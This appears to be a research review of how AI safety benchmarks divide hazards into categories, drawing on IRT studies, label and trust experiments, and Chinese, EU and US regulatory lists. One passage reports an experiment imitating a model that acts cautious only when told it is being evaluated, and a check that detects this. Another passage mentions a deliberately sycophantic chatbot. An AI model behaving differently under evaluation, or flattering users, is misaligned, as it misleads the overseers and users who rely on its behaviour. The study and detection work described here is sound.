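*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) is the largest study of whether safety is one ability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. The prompts include harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and questions that test truthfulness.

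The researchers first fitted the formula above to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then calculated the correlations between these abilities across the 134 models with complete scores. They applied factor analysis, which is used to find a small number of underlying scales, or factors, that could produce those correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

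| Factor | Benchmarks that define it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | The two abilities correlate at 0.58 |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether models refuse harmful requests. Different teams wrote their prompts and categories, but the two benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order. A buyer who has seen a model's overall score on one learns little more about its general strictness from the other.

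OR-Bench-Hard gives models higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models' abilities on it correlate at between −0.67 and −0.77 with their abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse more of the dangerous requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones. Dividing the dangerous requests into 12 or 314 hazard categories would not reveal these extra refusals, because the harmless requests belong to no hazard category. A developer could improve its rate in every category by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

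The trade-off also makes a simple average hard to interpret. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the unadjusted scores from all eight benchmarks, a model ranking based on 25 random prompts correlated at 0.65 with the ranking from the full average. The correlation rose to 0.82 after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that refusals counted in the same direction on every benchmark. The reversal makes the average a more consistent measure of strictness, but a stricter model may be less useful. The researchers recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

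The main analysis gives each benchmark a single ability, which merges its prompts on weapons, fraud and every other subject before the search for factors. It therefore could not have found a separate factor for privacy, for example, and the three factors do not show that three hazard categories are enough. The eight benchmarks also did not include AIR-Bench.

The researchers also ran a check that ignored the benchmark labels and fitted the scales directly to 5,055 individual prompts. Adding a second scale greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fitting, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth helped even less. In principle, this check could have detected a hazard that divided models on hundreds of prompts. But the researchers stopped at four scales, and a weakness affecting only 20 prompts would barely change the fit.

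The third factor is also less secure than the other two. Only AdvBench and Health-ORSC define it, and they are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, so their correlation could partly reflect this shared method. The factor's name, "contextual harm", suits Health-ORSC better than AdvBench, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues class as a test of refusing harmful requests. The statistical criteria for choosing the number of factors gave different answers, and the researchers regard only the finding of at least two factors as robust.

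Factor analysis can explain only differences between models. The researchers removed 188 prompts that had no usable answers or produced the same result from every model. This is sensible for comparing models, but a regulator would want to know about a hazard on which they all fail. The tests also used single responses of limited length, so the factors do not cover long conversations or tool use.

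### Subject of the harm and kind of request

HarmBench allows a more direct comparison because its designers divided the same prompts in two ways. They sorted them into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and misinformation, and also into three kinds: direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked which division better explains the results of 81 models in the HELM Safety data they downloaded in June 2026.

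They began with the four HELM Safety datasets that could plausibly measure one attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of these, models passed between 92% and 94% of prompts on average, which left too little variation to analyse. On HarmBench they passed 67%. (The researchers counted a response as a pass only if both of HELM's judges gave it full marks.)

The researchers then hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and predicted them from the rest. They measured accuracy by log-loss, which is lower when a statistical model gives the actual result a higher probability. The last column converts each log-loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) given to the actual result.

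| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for all prompts (best version) | 0.322 | 72.5% |
| Three scales, by kind of request | 0.258 | 77.3% |
| Seven scales, by subject | 0.255 | 77.5% |

A single scale is clearly not enough, but seven subjects predict hardly better than three kinds of request. The difference of 0.003 is smaller than the usual variation between random splits of the data.

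Much of the improvement over one scale comes from copyright, which is a separate category under both divisions. In the three-scale model, direct requests and requests within a scenario correlate at 0.79, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, whereas the other prompts mainly test whether it recognises and declines a harmful request. After the researchers removed the copyright prompts, separating direct requests from scenarios still improved predictions in all five random splits of the data, but only slightly, with log-loss falling from 0.293 to 0.278.

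These results favour dividing prompts by the way a model fails, at least for predicting results efficiently. The seven subjects may still be useful. Apart from copyright, they generally correlate at about 0.65 to 0.85, and each has between 22 and 100 prompts. Most would therefore meet Sinharay's rule of thumb for the length and correlation of useful subscores, though he meant it for exams with far more test-takers than the 81 models here, many of which come from the same few developers.

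Seven subjects are also a coarse list, shorter than AILuminate's. Testing a deep taxonomy the same way would mean estimating hundreds of scales from the results of fewer than a hundred models, which is too little data. The audit therefore leaves open whether leaf categories contain real and distinct differences.

The audit's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models is of more practical use to buyers. Stewart and colleagues matched models with similar overall ability on HarmBench and looked for prompts on which one developer's models still did better. Their main test flagged 13 of the 398 prompts. It flagged only one when they matched models on ability for the same kind of request, and two, both about cybercrime, when they matched by subject.

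Some apparent differences between developers may therefore come from combining unlike prompts in a single score. Two models can have the same total because one is better at refusing direct requests and the other at withholding copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues caution that the narrower scores could also hide real differences, because they use the same prompts that the test examines. The disappearance of the flags does not prove that the two developers' models behave alike.

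### Ranking models and repairing one

HarmBench is the clearest example of a benchmark where a few prompts can be enough to rank models, even though a single scale cannot explain their results. Spagliardi and colleagues ranked held-out models using 17 random HarmBench prompts, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the full test. Stewart and colleagues, using a similar pool of models, found that one scale could not account for the pattern of passes and failures on the same benchmark.

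A ranking depends on the largest differences between models, and general strictness accounts for many of these. A developer repairing a model needs to know how that model fails, even if other models rarely fail in the same way. If one model in a hundred gave out log-in credentials, its developer should fix that fault first. But a factor analysis would miss it, because it would add almost nothing to the variance across the hundred models.

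Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide direct evidence that models with similar scores can fail on different prompts. They compared 8,911 pairs of models and estimated that, for 41 pairs, a 40-prompt test would not tell the two models apart on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in these pairs still had different results on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of this disagreement is noise. When the researchers collected a model's responses again, a median of 2.8% of its results changed on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA. But a developer that copied the plan for fixing a model with similar scores could still spend much of its effort on the wrong prompts.

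Another of their experiments shows how little an overall score may respond to a change in one category. To imitate a model that behaves well only when tested, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every prompt in one version, only to the model's weakest harm category in another, and only when a certain phrase appeared in a third. Applying it to every prompt raised the estimated HarmBench ability by a median of 1.69 units, while the narrower versions raised it by 0.24 to 0.35.

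If a model originally handles a prompt with a discrimination of 1 safely half the time, an increase of 1.69 units would raise the predicted chance of a safe response to 84%, while an increase of 0.24 to 0.35 units would raise it to 56–59%. The experiment was about deception, but an honest repair confined to the weakest category would probably have a similarly small effect on the total. A developer who watched only the total could therefore underestimate a successful repair.

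The researchers could detect most of the narrow changes by checking whether a model failed prompts that models of its ability usually pass, or passed ones they usually fail. This check flagged 90% of the runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category, but it also flagged 10% of genuine models. It could serve as a warning that a model has an unusual pattern of results that its overall score doesn't show. The developer would then need the categories, and the prompts themselves, to identify the pattern.

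This suggests using different tests at different stages of development. A developer could run a short test on every new version of a model to check whether its general behaviour had changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The money saved could pay for a detailed test of the few versions the developer was considering for release.

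The evidence that fine categories help developers fix models is still indirect, because none of these studies used category scores to retrain a model. A fair experiment would train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of new examples. One set would target the leaf categories in which the model did worst, and the other would cover the broad parent categories evenly. The experimenters would then test both copies on fresh prompts, because a leaf category chosen for its bad score will usually score better on a second test even without any training. They would also need to include harmless requests, to check that the copy with fewer violations had not simply become more likely to refuse.

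## Trials and interviews on how readers use summaries and detail

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people make different decisions when the same AI safety results are divided into different numbers of hazard categories. The closest trials concern nutrition labels, hospital reports and trust labels for AI products. Most of the AI trials measure whether a label makes people trust a product more, not whether it helps them choose a safer one.

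### Adding principles to an AI trust label

The closest match to this question is one of three experiments by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*. They asked 232 people to imagine applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with MyJob, a fictional AI system. One group saw no label, another saw a plain seal for trustworthy AI, and a third saw the same seal with seven requirements listed on it, taken from guidelines by a European Commission expert group. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their affective trust in MyJob, with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", and their cognitive trust, which covered its competence.

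The table gives the increase over no label for the hiring system in all three experiments. (The last column combines the paper's estimate for low-stakes systems with its adjustment for high-stakes ones.)

| Measure | Study 1, plain seal | Study 2, plain seal | Study 2, seal with seven requirements | Study 3, seal with seven requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the study | 128 | 232 | 232 | 846 |
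| Affective trust | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.97 | 0.87 |
| Cognitive trust | 0.95 | 2.06 | 2.63 | 0.81 |
| Intention to use | 1.10 | 2.21 | 2.46 | 0.72 |

In Study 2's direct comparison, the longer label raised affective trust by 0.41 points more than the plain seal and cognitive trust by 0.55 points more, and both differences were statistically significant. The plain seal still produced nearly four-fifths of the longer label's gain in trust and about nine-tenths of its gain in intention to use.

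The seven requirements are also quite unlike seven hazard grades because MyJob had passed them all, so the longer label only added good news. A real breakdown of hazard grades would often include a bad grade among the good ones, and the experiment doesn't show whether readers would notice it or weigh it correctly. It also didn't test whether participants understood the requirements.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The longer label had a smaller effect in Study 3 than the plain seal had in Study 2, so who took part seems to matter more than the label's seven extra lines. The first two studies recruited mainly young people through social media, most of them living in Germany. Study 3 used a sample chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Its control group read a statement that the system had no certification label, which if anything should have widened the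 gap between the groups.

Study 3 also found that exposure to a labelled system lowered cognitive trust in an unlabelled one. This could be a problem for a voluntary scheme, since a product may lack a label only because nobody has tested it.

### One colour for one criterion or for seven

Two experiments by the psychologist Christina Pfeuffer allow a rough comparison between a narrow label and a broad one. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), 102 people saw imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, each with a red, yellow or green light indicating how well it protected data. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (2026), 100 people saw the same lights but were told that each colour combined all seven European requirements.

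In both experiments, trust and the extra amount that participants would pay rose from red to yellow to green. Pfeuffer concludes that single-criterion and combined labels are both effective, and they did change people's ratings. But she assigned the colours to the products at random and did not explain how the seven requirements added up to one colour. Participants were willing to act on a summary without knowing what went into it. A benchmark's publisher could expect the same of its readers, so it would have to make sure that nothing with a serious fault got a green rating.

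The effect sizes in the two experiments are not comparable, because the second used different trust questions and more realistic product pictures. Its results are also reported as Bayes factors, which express how strongly the data favour an effect rather than its size.

People rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a yellow label, even in the second experiment, where unlabelled products appeared among red, yellow and green ones. If readers treat missing hazard grades the same way, they may assume that a system is middling in every category the publisher leaves out. No one seems to have tested this for individual categories.

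The first experiment also compared the lights with a text version of the same three levels. The text produced more trust and less anxiety, while the lights made people willing to pay more. A summary's presentation can therefore change its effect even when the amount of detail stays the same, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of detail when comparing real labels.

### Conflicting results on trust seals

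Researchers disagree about whether an AI seal increases trust. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults that matched the census in age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss seal, and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned it.

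Average trust rose by 9.1 points for high-stakes systems (from 49.4 to 58.5) and by 6.6 points for low-stakes ones (from 66.7 to 73.3). The researchers describe the effect as more pronounced when the stakes are high. However, when the changes are divided by how much they varied between people, the effect on trust is almost the same for high-stakes and low-stakes systems (0.51 and 0.50 standard deviations). The effect on willingness to use the system differs more (0.48 and 0.27). In the larger third study by de Almeida and colleagues, the stakes made no significant difference to the label's effect on trust or intention to use.

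The Swiss survey had no group that rated the systems twice without learning about a label. Participants could easily have guessed that the second rating was supposed to be higher, so some of the increase may come from the design.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, though they increased it among participants who trusted the issuing institution. *Explained or Certified?*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI of a study with 436 participants, also reports no effect of seals on trust, but the summary is weaker evidence than the study itself would be.

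Trust in the issuer could explain part of the conflict. The Digital Trust Label requires a third-party audit, and participants in Study 3 by de Almeida and colleagues read that a specialised foundation had awarded the seal after experts checked the system. Who issues a safety grade may therefore matter more to the public than the number of categories under it.

Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who did not work with AI, and their answers are more relevant to how to divide risk. The Digital Trust Label groups 35 audit criteria into four categories. The researchers asked the interviewees whether each category's definition matched what they had expected.

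| Category | Criteria | Interviewees whose expectation matched |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Data protection | 8 | 9 of 12 |
| Reliability | 9 | 8 of 12 |
| Fair user interaction | 6 | 2 of 12 |

The name "Fair user interaction" confused people because it was too abstract. The category covers automated decisions and equal treatment of users, among other things, but it has the fewest criteria of the four, so the number of items did not cause the confusion. Broad hazard categories are prone to the same problem because one phrase has to describe many subjects. Few readers would guess that AILuminate's "nonviolent crimes" includes labour trafficking. A publisher could print two or three examples beside each name without adding any categories.

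Some interviewees thought that categories overlapped, particularly security and data protection. One dismissed the four headings as "beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". Others wanted to know how the auditors weighted the criteria. In the survey, 81% preferred a system with a label to one without, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

### Labels and warnings during use

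A label seen before purchase may have little influence once people start using the product. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, average trust was 3.53 for a certified system and 3.19 for an uncertified one. Afterwards, the certificate had no direct effect on trust, which depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified. This account is again secondhand, but the finding is plausible for ordinary accuracy, which users can often judge themselves. They are much less likely to learn from experience that a chatbot would help somebody make a weapon, so a safety label might influence them for longer.

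More specific information doesn't necessarily change what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to the same chatbot, which was designed to agree with them too readily. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, one adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or one about harm to relationships and well-being. As the title indicates, the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The experiment was large enough to detect small differences, of about 0.15 standard deviations, between each labelled group and the unlabelled one.

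These banners named a single hazard during a conversation, after the user had chosen the product. A buyer comparing two products can act on a warning by picking the other one. The result is more worrying for publishers who expect the public to read about a chatbot's weakness and then use the chatbot more carefully.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) offers some evidence on which subjects users want warnings about. The researchers showed people real-time warnings about AI responses and let them rate each one as helpful or unhelpful. Users rated 80% of the warnings about relying on AI for health or legal matters as helpful (120 ratings), but only 42% of those about a chatbot presenting itself as human-like (92 ratings). Participants reported checking consequential or doubtful claims more often, though most conversations continued without an explicit response to the warning.

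The two subjects with the most ratings were possible hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and overconfidence, neither of which is an AILuminate hazard category. Unsafe or toxic content received only four ratings. Ordinary users may therefore get little practical help from a finer division of hazards they seldom encounter, though a parent choosing a chatbot for a child would have different concerns. Five of the 13 subjects had five ratings or fewer, too few to judge.

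### Summaries in supermarkets and hospitals

*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test of summaries against detail, a randomised trial in 60 French supermarkets. The organisers put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products, and the researchers analysed about 1.7 million purchases. Two of the four label designs gave each product one overall rating, and the other two gave separate information on nutrients such as fat, sugar and salt.

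Nutri-Score, a summary label with coloured letters from A to E, worked best. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each food category by 14% but had no effect on purchases of the less healthy ones. The overall nutritional quality of the labelled foods people bought improved by only 2.5%. Surveys in the shops suggested Nutri-Score attracted attention and made products easier to rank.

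The trial supports giving a summary to people who choose quickly among many similar products. It is less clear that the level of detail made the difference, since the labels also varied in colour and layout, and one summary label did less well than Nutri-Score. The scientific evidence that Nutri-Score works is disputed, and *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 article that calls it insufficient.

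Trading qualities off in a single score also makes more sense for food than for AI safety. A shopper can balance a salty soup with a less salty dinner, but a low rate of defamation doesn't compensate for helping someone to exploit a child. An AI summary would need a rule that stops good results in some categories from cancelling a very bad result in another.

The effects in the French trial were on average 17 times smaller than those in comparable laboratory studies of food labels. All the AI label experiments described above used questionnaires, hypothetical products or short online tasks. The reduction may not be the same for AI, but labels could affect actual purchases far less than a gain of one or two points on a seven-point scale suggests.

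*Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) describes three experiments in which adults compared imaginary hospitals. People understood the information better, and more often chose a high-quality hospital, when the reports left out less relevant facts or made the important ones easier to interpret. The benefit was greatest for people who were less comfortable with numbers.

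This is a good argument against giving a member of the public 314 violation rates, but it doesn't support a single grade, because the researchers removed less relevant information and kept the quality measures that mattered for the choice. Hospital patients largely agree on which measures matter, while AI buyers don't, because their uses differ. A publisher therefore can't remove the same categories for everyone, but it could let buyers select a use and show them only the grades that matter for it.

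Researchers could directly test how much detail AI buyers need by giving them a task with a better and a worse answer. *Ask the Experts* (2020), a study of labels for internet-connected devices, offers a useful set-up. It showed 15 non-expert consumers two imaginary security cameras with the same price and features but different privacy and security practices. Each camera had a short label on its box and a longer one on a mock shopping website. Interviewers asked participants to compare the cameras and explain what risks they would face. The answers could reveal misunderstandings that a trust rating would miss.

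A trial for AI could ask participants to choose a chatbot for a bank's customers after seeing one grade, 12 grades or 45. In one task, two chatbots would have the same overall grade but one would be much worse on privacy. This would favour detail, because people who saw only the overall grade would have to guess. A second task should favour the summary, with one chatbot safer in nearly every category and slightly worse in a few that the bank could ignore. About 350 people per version would be enough to detect a rise in correct choices from 60% to 70% with the usual 80% power. The three versions would need about 1,050 people in total, fewer than half as many as the experiment on sycophancy labels.

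### Practitioners and prototype AI labels

Interviews can show what people look for and misread, but not which level of detail leads to better decisions. Fischer and colleagues showed prototype AI labels to 16 people, mostly in technical jobs. The labels were modelled on the EU's energy labels, and each had an overall letter grade and four coloured icons for accuracy, robustness to corrupted input, energy use and running time. None of the measures concerned harmful content.

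The two labels in the interviews were for models that classify images:

| Measure | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Robustness to corrupted input | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy per use, in watt-seconds | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| Running time, in seconds | 1.29 | 2.35 |
| **Overall grade** | **A** | **C** |

The second model was more accurate and more robust but got the lower grade because it used more energy and time. A hospital sorting scans might well prefer the second model, but would have picked the other one if the hospital saw only the letter grades. One interviewee, a software developer, asked how much each measure counted toward the overall grade.

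Interviewees liked the labels for quick comparisons and for explaining models to customers or managers. One said that a label helped him "to decide immediately". Many also wanted more detail. The researchers conclude that the labels, which gave four measures, were too technical for non-experts and not deep enough for experts. Interviewees also disagreed about who the labels were for, with some thinking of decision-makers and customers, and others of people who work intensively with AI.

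Several people misread the measures. One took robustness to mean that a model rarely hallucinates, which image classifiers don't do. Another wondered what a green icon meant for him. Some didn't notice that the icons were coloured until they saw the second label, which suggests that a grade is easier to interpret next to a competitor's. Members of the public who look up one chatbot often have no other grade to compare.

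The interviewees suggested fitting the label to the reader, with a second page of definitions, an interactive dashboard, and weights that a user could set. One imagined entering his boss's priorities on a website and downloading the resulting label. For a safety benchmark, adjustable weights would suit a buyer with a specific use, but they would also let a vendor choose weights that make its product look good. Fischer and colleagues warn that flexible labels could hide trade-offs in this way. A publisher could reduce this danger by always printing one fixed set of grades beside the customised one.

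Interviewees had hardly mentioned energy use when describing what they needed from AI, but they began to discuss it once they saw it on the label. Choosing a dozen hazard categories for a safety label could similarly draw buyers' attention to those hazards and away from ones that appear only in a technical appendix.

The sample limits what these interviews can show about the public. Eight participants rated themselves as AI engineers, three as experts, four as users and one as a beginner. The researchers offered a category for complete novices, but none applied. Five of the 16 had previously worked with one or more of the researchers. Participants who said that non-experts would benefit from labels were mostly speaking for other people.

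Developers and other regular users of AI may also care how closely a risk report fits their task. *RiskRAG* (2025) compared a new kind of risk report with ordinary model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's purpose and limits. In a preliminary study, people who used AI at work read one report of each kind, in random order, and wrote an email based on the first. On average, they rated the new reports 4.17 for explaining risks clearly, against 3.75 for the model cards, and they also rated the new reports higher for relevance to the use in the task. The two formats differ in more than depth, and the clarity ratings do not measure what readers understood.

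### Disclosure forms for local-government buyers

Public buyers often get details about AI products from a form that the vendor fills in. The GovAI Coalition, a group of hundreds of US local governments, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet for each product. A team including researchers at Carnegie Mellon University analysed completed FactSheets and interviewed vendors and public-sector staff. *New research*, a summary by one team member, reports that the answers were generally not informative enough for a purchasing decision.

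Vendors often left out basic facts about system design, training data and performance. One wrote that its chatbot "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" but gave no figure. The form already had a place for this information, so splitting the question into narrower ones would not necessarily have produced more. Vendors also worried that transparency laws could make their answers public.

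The team found three competing purposes for the form. Agencies wanted to assess quality, many vendors wanted to advertise, and both saw the form as a way to build a working relationship. *New research* recommends the third, with the FactSheet starting a conversation in which the vendor gradually discloses more. This may work well for a city that has already chosen a supplier, but it is less helpful earlier, when officials have to compare ten vendors and cannot build a relationship with each.

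Benchmark scores could fill part of that gap because a tester independent of the vendor produces them. Like the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed, a city could use bad grades to rule out the weakest products and then decide what to ask the remaining vendors. If a chatbot for housing applicants had a poor privacy grade, officials could ask to see the results for home addresses and bank details before signing a contract.

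## Categories written into laws, standards and certification

City officials buying a chatbot can decide which grades to look at and how bad a result they will accept, but regulators need to tell companies in advance what to test and what counts as a pass. The main official lists in China, the EU and the United States name between four and 31 risks. Only the Chinese texts also set the number of test questions and a pass mark.

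### China's 31 risks and single pass mark

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, a Chinese national committee for cybersecurity standards, lists 31 risks in five groups. Companies assess their services against it when they file them with the authorities. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the 31 risks and the minimum numbers of test questions.

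| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 31 | | 1,130 |

The whole question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, so a company with exactly 2,000 can place the other 870 wherever it likes.

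The list divides some risks much more finely than others. It treats discrimination by age, occupation and region of origin as separate risks but groups violence, obscenity and pornography into one. No entry names biological or chemical weapons. Elsewhere in the text, TC260 tells companies to watch for them but doesn't require any test questions about them.

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the responses must contain none of the 31 risks. The 2025 standard requires the service to reach 90% on each of two samples, one judged by people and the other by software.

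Neither text sets a pass mark for any single risk. Suppose a bank has exactly 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 20 for each of the seven risks to other people's rights, which include privacy, defamation and danger to health. A service that failed all 140 of these questions and passed all the others would score about 93% and meet the standard.

A 90% pass mark for every risk would close this gap but would also fail many good services. A service with a true violation rate of 5% on every risk, half the permitted level, is virtually certain to pass the pooled test. If assessors instead scored each risk separately, using the minimum number of questions, the service would have a 96% chance of passing a risk with 50 questions and a 92% chance of passing one with 20, but only about a 17% chance of passing all 31. With 200 questions per risk, its chance of passing all 31 would rise to about 96%,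 but people would have to judge 6,200 responses instead of 1,000.

An easier solution would be to keep the pooled mark and add a loose limit for each risk, such as 30% violations. The service with a 5% rate would break that limit by chance about once in 2,000 assessments. A service that failed half the requests on a 20-question risk would break it 94% of the time. Assessors would again need to use every question on each risk, since a random half of the bank would include only about ten of the 20.

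The Chinese texts also prevent a company from passing by making its service refuse everything. The company needs one bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. In random samples of at least 300 from each, the service must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer cover 13 subjects, some of which, such as age, occupation and health, also appear among the discrimination risks. The service therefore has to distinguish a discriminatory request about old people from an ordinary question about them.

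It is less clear how strictly companies must follow the minimum numbers. The 2024 text requires them to cover all 31 risks but only recommends the minimums of 50 and 20 questions, and missing those minimums does not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard includes the 90% mark in its main requirements but puts the list of risks and the testing method in appendices headed "for reference".

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee compliance with the law. *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a Conventus Law analysis of an earlier draft, found that the list of risks generally matched China's rules on online content, and was sometimes more detailed, but did not fully reproduce them. In the final versions, any prohibition missing from the list falls under a catch-all risk, "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations".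 Each company tests that risk with whatever examples it thinks of, so two companies with the same score may have tested quite different things.

### Four risks in the EU code and twelve in the NIST guide

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has a much shorter list. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It names four systemic risks, or risks that could harm society on a large scale: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers also have to look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

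The code requires developers to evaluate their models for each systemic risk they identify. Developers choose suitable tests and define the levels of risk they consider acceptable, and the code does not give them a set of prompts or a common pass mark. Two developers can therefore report on the same four risks without producing comparable results.

AI 600-1 (2024), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists 12 risks. Several resemble a benchmark's hazard categories: information about weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; data privacy; harmful bias; and intellectual property. Three more are confabulation (confidently stated falsehood), information integrity and information security. The remaining three are environmental impacts, the way people and AI systems work together, and problems with components from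 outside suppliers. Testing a model with prompts could not measure its environmental impact and would reveal little about its suppliers. NIST suggests actions for managing the risks but does not require a test for each one.

| Text | Risks named | Test for each risk | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260, 2024 | 31 | Required, with recommended numbers of questions | 90% overall |
| Standardization Administration of China, 2025 | 31 | Part of the reference method, with 50 or 20 questions each | 90% overall |
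| EU code of practice | 4, plus others the developer identifies | Required, but the developer chooses the tests | Developer defines acceptable risk |
| NIST AI 600-1 | 12 | Not required | None |

To test once and translate the results for several authorities, a company would need a crosswalk, a table that maps one taxonomy's categories onto another's. Crosswalks work best from narrow categories to broad ones. AIR-Bench has separate leaf categories for hate speech about age and about occupation. These correspond roughly to two of the Chinese discrimination risks, and a publisher could also merge them into NIST's risk of dangerous, violent or hateful content. AILuminate's hate grade would fit under the same NIST risk, but nobody could divide it afterwards into nine kinds of discrimination.

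Even a detailed mapping between the EU and Chinese lists leaves gaps. The EU code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, but China's list of 31 risks has no separate entry for it, so a test built for the Chinese list would provide no separate score for loss of control.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

A legal prohibition can be much narrower than any of the categories in these lists. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this ban to the AI Act, along with one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's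 *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

The closest AILuminate category is sex-related crimes, where non-consensual sharing of intimate content is one of several examples. A good grade in that category can't show compliance with the ban, because it combines responses about several crimes and could hide a weakness on this one. AILuminate also tests only text, while the ban covers images, video, audio and similar material. Reporting a separate rate for the sharing example would still measure the wrong conduct, because sharing an intimate picture is different from generating one. A chatbot could refuse to help someone share such a picture and still be connected to an image generator that produces one.

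A leaf category that matched the ban would have to follow its legal boundaries. The regulation describes many of these boundaries in enough detail to suggest test cases.

| Feature | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Person shown | An identifiable real person | An invented person |
| Style | Realistic | Cartoonish or physically impossible |
| Content | Intimate parts or sexually explicit activity | Partial nudity that shows neither |
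| Editing an intimate image | Increasing the exposure | Changing only the background or contrast |
| Consent | Missing or not explicit | Freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit |

A tester could turn each row into pairs of requests that differ in only one respect. The pairs would show whether a system blocks the banned material and whether it also blocks lawful uses, such as a clothes try-on app. Adult volunteers could supply photographs and consent to the test, but nothing given to the system would indicate their consent.

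Tests for child sexual abuse material are harder to arrange, because a system that fails may produce illegal material during the test. The regulation allows for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, but only where national law provides a defence.

A violation rate would still not show whether a company had complied. Selling an app designed for nudification is illegal in the EU, whatever its benchmark results. For other systems, the ban on sale depends on whether the banned material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whether the company has taken "reasonable and adequate" measures against it. To check whether an outcome is reproducible, testers would need to repeat their requests. They would also need to try the obvious ways around the safeguards, because the company must account for foreseeable misuse.

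The regulation sets no maximum violation rate. If a system produces no banned images in 299 independent requests, its true violation rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. At 100,000 such requests a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 banned images. An authority might reasonably find that inadequate, especially if competitors did better, because under the regulation, safeguards should keep up with the state of the art. A company must also correct misuse that users report, and a test before release can't show whether it will.

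Regulators may therefore need results at two depths. A pass line requires a short, stable list of categories, with enough prompts in each to keep good systems from failing by chance. Investigating a possible breach of one prohibition requires a leaf category with the same boundaries as the prohibition and enough prompts of its own. The taxonomy can be deeper in some areas than in others. An authority responsible for the nudification ban needs to separate real people from invented ones, but has little use for a finer division of defamation.

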